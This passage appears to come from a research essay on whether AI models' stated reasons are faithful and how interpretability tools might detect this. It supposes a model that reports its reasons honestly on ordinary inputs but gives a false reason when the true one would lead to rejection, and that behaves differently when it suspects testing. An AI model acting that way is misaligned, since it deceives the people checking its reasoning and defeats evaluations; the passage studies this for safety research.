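A model with a similar motive could describe its reasons accurately on ordinary inputs, earning a high average score, and give a false reason only when the true one would lead someone to reject its answer. A test would catch this only if it included such cases and the model didn't behave differently when tested. Mayne and colleagues occasionally saw signs that models recognised the evaluation.

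Karvonen and colleagues say that no clean edit can settle some questions, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed a model's answer. They consider their null result a bad sign for using the tools on such questions. The tools may do better on this question than on ordinary behaviour, because a suspicion that appears nowhere in the prompt is closer to the hidden content the tools found in earlier tests. But finding the suspicion in the activations wouldn't show that it affected the answer.
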